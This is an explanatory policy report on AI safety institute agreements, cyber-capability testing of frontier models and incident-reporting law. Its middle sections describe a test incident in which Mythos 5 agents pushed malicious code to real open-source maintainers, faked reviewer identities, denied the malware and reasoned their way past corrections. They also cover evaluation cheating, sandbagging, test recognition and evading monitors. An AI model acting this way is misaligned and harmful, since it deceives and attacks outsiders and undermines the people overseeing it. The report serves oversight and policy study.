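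These scores measure what companies disclosed, which isn't quite the same as whether they kept their promises. The companies had promised to publish proof under only one commitment, on public reporting. Google got no point for sharing with government, yet Isaac and Larter write that Google DeepMind had been working with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The scoring can also be too generous. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their point by signing an agreement that permitted access, which doesn't show that either company would have alerted the government as soon as something went wrong.

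Google and Microsoft signed comparable agreements in May 2026, so at least four of the 16 companies (25%) would now earn the point under the same test. xAI also signed one, but it was not among the 16.

Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that outsiders can verify, for instance through a public report after six months. The newest American promises partly meet this standard. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that includes independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Auditors can examine evidence that Wang and colleagues could not, but the public can judge whether the companies kept their promises only if someone publishes the findings.

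### Which terms would a crisis need?

The public terms are about testing. They don't provide for an emergency, although the unpublished American texts may contain more than NIST has announced.

A company would first need a duty to notify the institute when it discovers that a model has caused serious harm or is far more dangerous than expected. The promise in the DSIT memorandum to exchange information on "emerging security risks" comes closest, but it sets no deadline and doesn't mention incidents. NIST says only that its agreements "support information-sharing". The American rule of October 2026 requiring developers to report security incidents came from the president's task force, not these agreements.

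Responding to a crisis also requires people who can be reached at any hour, but none of the public texts provides for round-the-clock contacts on either side. The daily channels between Anthropic and the institutes show that close contact is possible, but they were used for planned testing, when everybody knew that a problem might turn up. NIST drafted its agreements to be flexible enough for a rapid response to advances in AI, but that flexibility doesn't provide for someone to be on call in an emergency.

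It is harder to tell whether the agreements cover models that a company uses only internally. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, so it evidently has access to more than finished products. But the 2024 announcement tied access to a model's public release, and the British text doesn't make clear whether "frontier models" include one that Google DeepMind never plans to sell. A dangerous model may never be released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test environment, and an institute that waits for a release might not have been looking there.

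The last missing term is access to the company's logs, which investigators would need to trace an attack or find out how many other users had tried the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI shared classifier scores and monitor reasoning, which helped the institutes test safeguards, but neither company described a standing right to see customers' records. In Britain, the Google DeepMind memorandum also requires a suitable data-sharing agreement before the two sides can process personal data between them, and users' conversations are full of personal data. This protection is sensible in normal times, but in an emergency lawyers might have to negotiate an agreement while the attack continued, unless the two sides had already prepared one with strict limits on when AISI could use it.

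## How do institutes find weaknesses that would matter in an emergency?

The agreements leave out much of what an emergency would require, but they do give the institutes models to test. Testers can then find out in advance what a model could help an attacker do, so officials don't have to guess during an attack.

### From a threat to a test

Testers start an evaluation by working out how somebody could use, say, a model that writes good code to attack a power company. They then look for the steps at which the model's help would make the most difference. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this risk modelling. The institute prioritises the dangers that could do the most harm and those where government knows things that others don't. Besides cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, it studies whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether they can act on their own in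 ways that limit human oversight. Ideally, testers decide beforehand which result would count as dangerous, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results. In 2024, AISI had only begun to set such thresholds.

AISI then chooses which models to test, concentrating on those likely to match or beat the best available. It uses the computing power used in training as a rough guide, though it admits that this could miss a dangerous model. A model may need retesting after release, for instance when its developer connects it to new tools. For a capability evaluation, the developer supplies a version with some or all safeguards turned off.

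The tests that need the fewest resources are sets of written questions, which a second model marks using a guide written by experts. For hacking, testers often use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network, larger and more realistic than these challenges, which the model has to work through from machine to machine. The testers must seal the range off from the real internet, which AISI failed to do in July 2026. For biological weapons, testers may compare people who work with the model against people who have only a search engine.

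AISI runs quick automated tests first and moves on to expensive ones if a result is worrying or surprising. This saves time, but if a quick test wrongly finds nothing, nobody may look further. AISI doesn't yet know how often that happens.

### Why testers look for the ceiling

Most users never ask a model to attack anything, so its ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to an emergency, in which a determined attacker may try hundreds of times and need to succeed only once. Testers therefore look for the most that the model could do for someone skilled and patient.

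To find out what a model can do, testers rewrite its instructions, train it further on similar tasks and build "scaffolding", which is software around the model that lets it use tools, manage files and work through a problem in many steps. Testers who skip one of these may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. If they tune their scaffolding on the same tasks used for the final score, the score will be too high, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

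Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a model may fail due to a broken tool or succeed through a shortcut that a real network wouldn't offer. A single run can use tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, far too many for a person to read closely. AISI has therefore built a program called Transect, which helps its staff follow an agent's work and pick out the parts to check.

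The findings go to the developer, which can repair its safeguards, and to the government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice for businesses. Trends can be as useful to officials as single results. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, rather than almost three times.

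### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. In the system card, a document about the model and its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. The company also said that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*.

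Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of partners, for defensive use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that Anthropic committed more than $100 million to this programme, called Project Glasswing, to "secure the world's most critical software". The partners were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. That only helps if the repairs reach the people who use the software before a rival releases a comparable model.

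AISI published its own results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

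The model did not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control physical machinery). It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would have attacked the machinery.

These results added independent evidence to Anthropic's announcement, which was useful because few outsiders could try the model and the company had an interest in making it sound impressive. AISI compared the model with other companies' models on tests that Anthropic had not designed. It could then tell officials fairly exactly what it had established, which was that the model could attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself once somebody had given it access.

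AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, concluded that the question was still open. That's fair for well-defended systems, but many organisations are not well defended. AISI also didn't check the claim about thousands of flaws in real software, since its own staff had planted the weaknesses in The Last Ones.

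Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed all the public evidence in June 2026 and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was much less sure that the model was better in practice at finding flaws. A seven-month jump matters a lot to defenders who had planned their repairs around the old trend. Epoch AI also reported sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the ability is harmless, because the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards and attackers need time to learn to use a new tool.

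### How soon other models could do the same

GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. A summary by the blogger ypyl (2026), *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks. It also took just over ten minutes to finish a reverse-engineering task (working out how a finished program functions) that had taken human experts hours. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available, unlike Mythos Preview. So Project Glasswing's partners had less than a month's head start over OpenAI's customers, although those customers got a version with safeguards.

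According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks models increasingly gain hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If that's right, a developer can't avoid the problem by declining to train its models for hacking, and an institute has to test every leading model.

The limits that AISI found in April didn't last either. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A minister who had read only the April results would have had outdated information within about five weeks.

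In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, concentrating on its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 and Kimi K3 produced none. A full exploit is an attack that lets the attacker run code on the target.

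Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and the intervals for 1 and 2 successes overlap heavily with that. The 41 exploit tasks are much better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind. Still, one success is enough to show that a model can finish the range. In April only a closed model under restricted release had done so, and less than four months later a model that anyone would soon be able to download had too.

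### Zero Energy

After its April tests, AISI said it needed harder cyber ranges because it would soon be unable to distinguish between the best models using undefended networks. It built one called Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The office, management and research systems are separate, and the protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The models started with a connection to it but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

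On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are far more conclusive than three in ten, since they put the plausible success rate above roughly 73%.

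| Model | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected its cybersecurity range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

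Zorz lists several qualifications to the result. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. No person or AI system was responding to the attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The test was also meant to require breaking into the outer machines first, but AISI had set up a router wrongly, which let the models reach protected services without doing so.

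Irregular, a private company, got a more modest result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two findings can both be true because Irregular used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. An official who hears that a model can or can't break into a hardened network should ask what network was tested.

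While these differences were still unresolved, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk had changed for all of them. In this case at least, a technical finding led to public advice almost immediately.

### Repairing safeguards

A capability evaluation does not show whether an ordinary user could use the dangerous ability. That depends on the safeguards, which institutes test separately by trying to bypass them.

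Testers who find a way past a model's safeguards check how reliably it works and on how many kinds of request. A trick that works once on one question matters much less than a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any forbidden topic. The testers report the method privately to the company, in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. Similarly, people who find flaws in software have long told the maker first and published later. In September 2025 AISI and the NCSC examined how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards.

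Experience with fixing weaknesses carries over only partly to an emergency. In 2025 OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but Anthropic had to redesign its safeguards. A classifier learns from examples what a dangerous request looks like, so engineers who block one wording may leave many others open. If they make the classifier much stricter, it will also turn away people with good reasons to ask, such as a nurse asking about a poison. A company might accept that for a few days in an emergency, but it would be better to test the stricter setting beforehand.

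It can also be hard to judge how serious a flaw is. CAISI, for example, at first misjudged the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Repairs don't last forever either. In February 2026 AISI presented an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that held up against human testers may still fail against automated attacks.

### What the scores leave out

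A model's score depends on the computing budget and tools that testers give it, so a failure shows only that the model couldn't do the task under those conditions. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so its result of 3 out of 10 probably understates what it could do with more. AISI later found that raising such limits even changes how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. Schneier pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found vulnerabilities as well as the leading models did when its user gave it more scaffolding.

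Models can also distort evaluation results. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators don't notice the cheating, they will credit a model with a skill it never used. The opposite problem is "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and recognising one may not be hard. In April 2026 an agent inside a sealed AISI test environment worked out the institute's name and who was operating it, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

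Even a good test may change very little when a model is downloadable. AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, and Moonshot went ahead with the release. The model's safeguards had already failed in testing. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026) pointed out that the company's filters no longer apply once people run their own copies. Nobody can recall those copies or repair them all. Developers can instead try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for protein models, though further training might undo it. Downloadable models also help defenders. Hugging Face used them when OpenAI's models attacked it in July.

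The hardest step is inferring from a simulated network what would happen in a real hospital, bank or power grid. The Zero Energy range has no cloud services, real users or old equipment, and most organisations have all three. A bank may have better defenders than any range, while a hospital may have machines it can't switch off for repairs and nobody watching the network at night. The harm from an attack also depends on things no range contains, such as whether surgeons can work from paper records. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a criminal group would be unlikely to leave a model to work alone if it got stuck.

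Real attacks have only loosely matched the test results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). It added that the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So the weaknesses that matter most in an emergency may be much more ordinary than the ones that make a test difficult. The NCSC still expects worse, and said in November that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years (*UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical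 infrastructure within two years*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Does anyone test under crisis conditions?

There is no public example of an institute testing a model under crisis conditions, such as a sudden surge in use, a failure of the company's monitoring or a rushed release. AISI's list of its published work from early 2024 to October 2026 includes no such test. The institutes may have run such tests in secret, but nobody outside could rely on that.

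The closest work is on monitors, the systems that companies use to watch their own AI agents. In July 2026, AISI described its staff's attempts to defeat frontier developers' internal monitors. Such tests show whether an agent could evade a working monitor, but in a crisis the monitor might be overloaded, or its warnings might reach an engineer who already has hundreds of others to read.

Testing for that would mean working with the company's whole system, including its staff, or with a realistic copy. None of the public agreements provides for this. A smaller test would be fairly easy to arrange, because OpenAI has already switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others, and the same method would show what gets through when one safeguard fails. A rushed release is harder to prepare for. Under AISI's 2024 scheme, testers could complete the lightest round of tests within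 a few days, but checking and reporting the results brought the total to one to two weeks. A developer that needed a new model within days, perhaps to replace one it had just withdrawn, might well release it before the institute reported its results.

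## What happened when a government test attacked real targets?

From 25 to 28 July 2026, during a routine AISI test of hacking ability, AI agents took action against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

### The set-up

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI gave agents running on seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs across the two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes two deliberate choices that made the attacks on real targets possible. AISI had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, as is usual in a capability evaluation, and had connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

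The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. But no comparable barrier separated the agents from the rest of the internet.

Most of the trouble came from Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model lacks the classifiers that protect Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart.

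### The attack on an open-source project

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its task. An open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, matched by coincidence, and the agent treated it as part of the exercise. The agent then proposed a change that looked like an ordinary fix but contained malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its target through software the target already trusts.

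The agent also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the code, and it emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When a GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a line from the agent's summarised reasoning about timing a fake endorsement so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

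A human maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for dangerous software, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. That isn't very reassuring, since many open-source maintainers are volunteers who review code in their spare time.

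The single run involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was less alarming. According to iTnews, the agent registered accounts with six real internet services and used them to set up an attack on the simulated network, but the attack failed.

### Alert, containment and disclosure

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

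An hour is fast, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from a system that monitored AISI's network in general, and nobody had built one to monitor the agents as they worked. The public warning on GitHub also came while the agent was still running, so someone outside AISI may have noticed the attack before AISI did.

AISI could act so quickly because the agents were running on its own machines. It wouldn't have that control over a model running inside a company.

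AISI's staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. Before publishing anything, AISI told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and investigated further with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its public post directs readers to advice from the NCSC but doesn't say whether AISI told the centre about the incident.

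AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's hacking law, but got no immediate answer.

### How to read the numbers

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
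|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned action in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. AISI had given Mythos 5 a difficult hacking task, an open internet connection and no classifiers, which is very different from ordinary use. AISI didn't test ordinary use, so the 21% figure isn't the chance that Mythos 5 will attack somebody when a customer uses it, and neither figure shows that ordinary use is safe.

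The total of 19 actions is even harder to interpret because most of them came from one agent's sustained effort to solve its task. If an agent creates a false account and then uses it to endorse malicious code, that might count as two actions even though both were part of one plan. Treating the 19 as independent events would greatly exaggerate how often an agent had gone wrong.

Counting runs is better, but even the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used them. If the first agent had left nothing behind, some later runs might have gone as AISI intended. The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty require independent runs, so they would give false precision here.

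### Why it happened, according to AISI

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents kept looking for a way to complete their task. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, which wrongly implied that there was no solution within the rules. The misconfigured prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the task.

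Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not thought these instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

AISI's most important admission is that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests in which it asked models to hack had the loosest controls.

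AISI had recent reasons to look again. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published its findings on cheating in its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases the model reaches its goal in a way its operators didn't intend.

Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with the internet on and the classifiers off, though that is easier to see afterwards. AISI had already answered some of this criticism by noting that other evaluators commonly used the same configuration. This makes the mistake easier to understand, but it also means the institute followed common practice when governments were relying on it to notice that the practice had become dangerous.

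### What AISI changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it reported that it had made all three and could restart most of its testing. Under the plans it set out in August, staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Monitors watch each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. AISI also designs its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

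The pause had a cost. AISI could not run its riskiest cyber tests for about two months, while models' hacking ability was growing quickly.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the new checks work. The wrongly configured router in the Zero Energy range is one small reason for doubt. It distorted a result rather than endangering anyone, but AISI's staff had again missed a mistake in a test's design.

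### Did the model treat its targets as real people?

In August, AISI could not say to what extent Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainers for characters in an exercise. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was more likely "genuinely real", but it kept treating the maintainers as part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They recreated the incident in a simulator with no internet connection. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent proposed its malicious code and inserted as many as 16 corrections, such as a statement that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about its situation.

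With about four corrections, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking, including in all 25 samples that contained the full 16 corrections. After the researchers added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 kept attacking in 3 of 25 samples.

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think that training may have favoured it by rewarding completed tasks. It could weaken one of the main safeguards on AI agents, because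 a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept these bad reasons.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models behaved the same way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. These aren't rates for ordinary use either, since every scenario began with a record of failed attempts to solve the challenge. GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret because its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fake in 89% of its runs.

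The same problem makes the results for Anthropic's newer models hard to interpret. These models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether they had become safer or only better at recognising the test, which a government would need to know before deciding whether to trust the next model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

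### Operator, investigator and publisher

AISI normally examines a company's product and passes on what it learns. In this case, it ran the agents itself, then investigated the incident and published the findings.

AISI acknowledged its own part in the incident from the start, though it could have blamed the model. Anthropic's first statement leaned towards blaming the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. By October, Anthropic was calling its model's behaviour severe, as Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day as AISI's analysis, so readers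 could compare the two.

AISI still needed Anthropic's help to investigate. Its August report quoted a smaller Anthropic model's summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning. At one point the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue, saying it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. For the October analysis, AISI had access to the full reasoning. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. In a faster emergency, officials might have to act before anyone had agreed on such terms. AISI also lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so its explanation of the motivated reasoning remains a hypothesis.

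There is a good case that AISI's openness should be a model for others. Within a week it had published an embarrassing account that included the number of runs, its mistakes in setting up the task and its outdated judgement about risk. The account gave critics such as Willison enough detail to argue against AISI using its own evidence, and other testers with the same set-up could avoid the same mistake. Being candid about its own failures also makes an institute more persuasive when it asks companies to disclose theirs. Only AISI could have done the first part of the investigation, because its staff had the machines and the transcripts. They then scanned about 40,000 past test runs for similar behaviour.

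However, an organisation that investigates itself also chooses which questions to ask. AISI's August post covers the decision to leave internet access open in a few sentences and doesn't say who made it or when anyone had last reviewed it. The October analysis is much more thorough, but it deliberately covers only the model's conduct. AISI also presented the incident as an example of the institute "surfacing" dangerous behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", which is a generous description given that the agent sent malicious code to strangers. The finding that nobody came to harm also rests on AISI's own investigation.

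AISI promised in August that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope. By 23 October AISI was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR. In late November, AISI's list of posts included no completed review.

METR had been much quicker with OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, publishing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI's own report had mostly confirmed what people already knew and found METR's far more revealing. An outside review might also reveal more about AISI's incident, but the transcripts can only show what the agents did. To find out why AISI gave them access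 to the open internet, METR would also have to question the people who approved the test.

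## Who must be told when a frontier model causes an incident, and how quickly?

AISI could largely choose whom to tell about its July 2026 incident, because Britain has no general duty to report what an AI model has done. Frontier developers have the same freedom in much of the world. California and the European Union are the main exceptions, and they differ in what counts as an incident and who receives the report.

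### The legal duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). It would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer.

These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

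- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law sets this at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, attacks or commits a serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.
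- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has come to serious harm.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs a confidential portal where developers and members of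 the public can file these reports.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may pass them to the federal government but don't have to. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. If one of these developers fails to report an incident, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no such fine for them.

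New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both use California's definition of a critical safety incident but shorten the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so developers can't wait until they finish investigating. Large developers must also give the state three named contacts, which the published voluntary agreements with the institutes don't require.

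Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The EU's duty covers more kinds of harm. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents can include a single death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

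The EU's code of practice defines "undue delay" in days. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, summarises the deadline as two to 15 days, depending on severity. Companies must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report must cover the chain of events and the root cause, which makes it far more useful to an investigator than California's short statement. Companies that sign the code also agree to look for incidents in press reports and research papers, and to give users a way to report them.

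The US Congress has passed no law creating a general duty to report AI incidents. The reporting rule that President Trump's AI task force announced in October 2026 came from the executive branch. In Britain, a company that loses personal data must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, but this duty doesn't cover AI incidents that involve no personal data.

| Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report | Is that an AI safety institute? |
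|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | No |
| New York | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | No |
| Illinois | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | No |
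| European Union | In force | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Yes, but it is also the regulator |
| US federal government | No general statute; task force demand since October 2026 | None in statute | None in statute | No statutory role for CAISI |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | None | Nobody | AISI relies on voluntary reports |

### Voluntary channels

Companies can also warn each other. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an information-sharing agreement, with signatories including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company that found a new way around its safeguards could tell its rivals before attackers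 tried the same method on their models.

The agreement is among companies, so one developer can warn another without any official seeing the warning. The Future of Life Institute also found the details of its use unclear, so outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly members share information.

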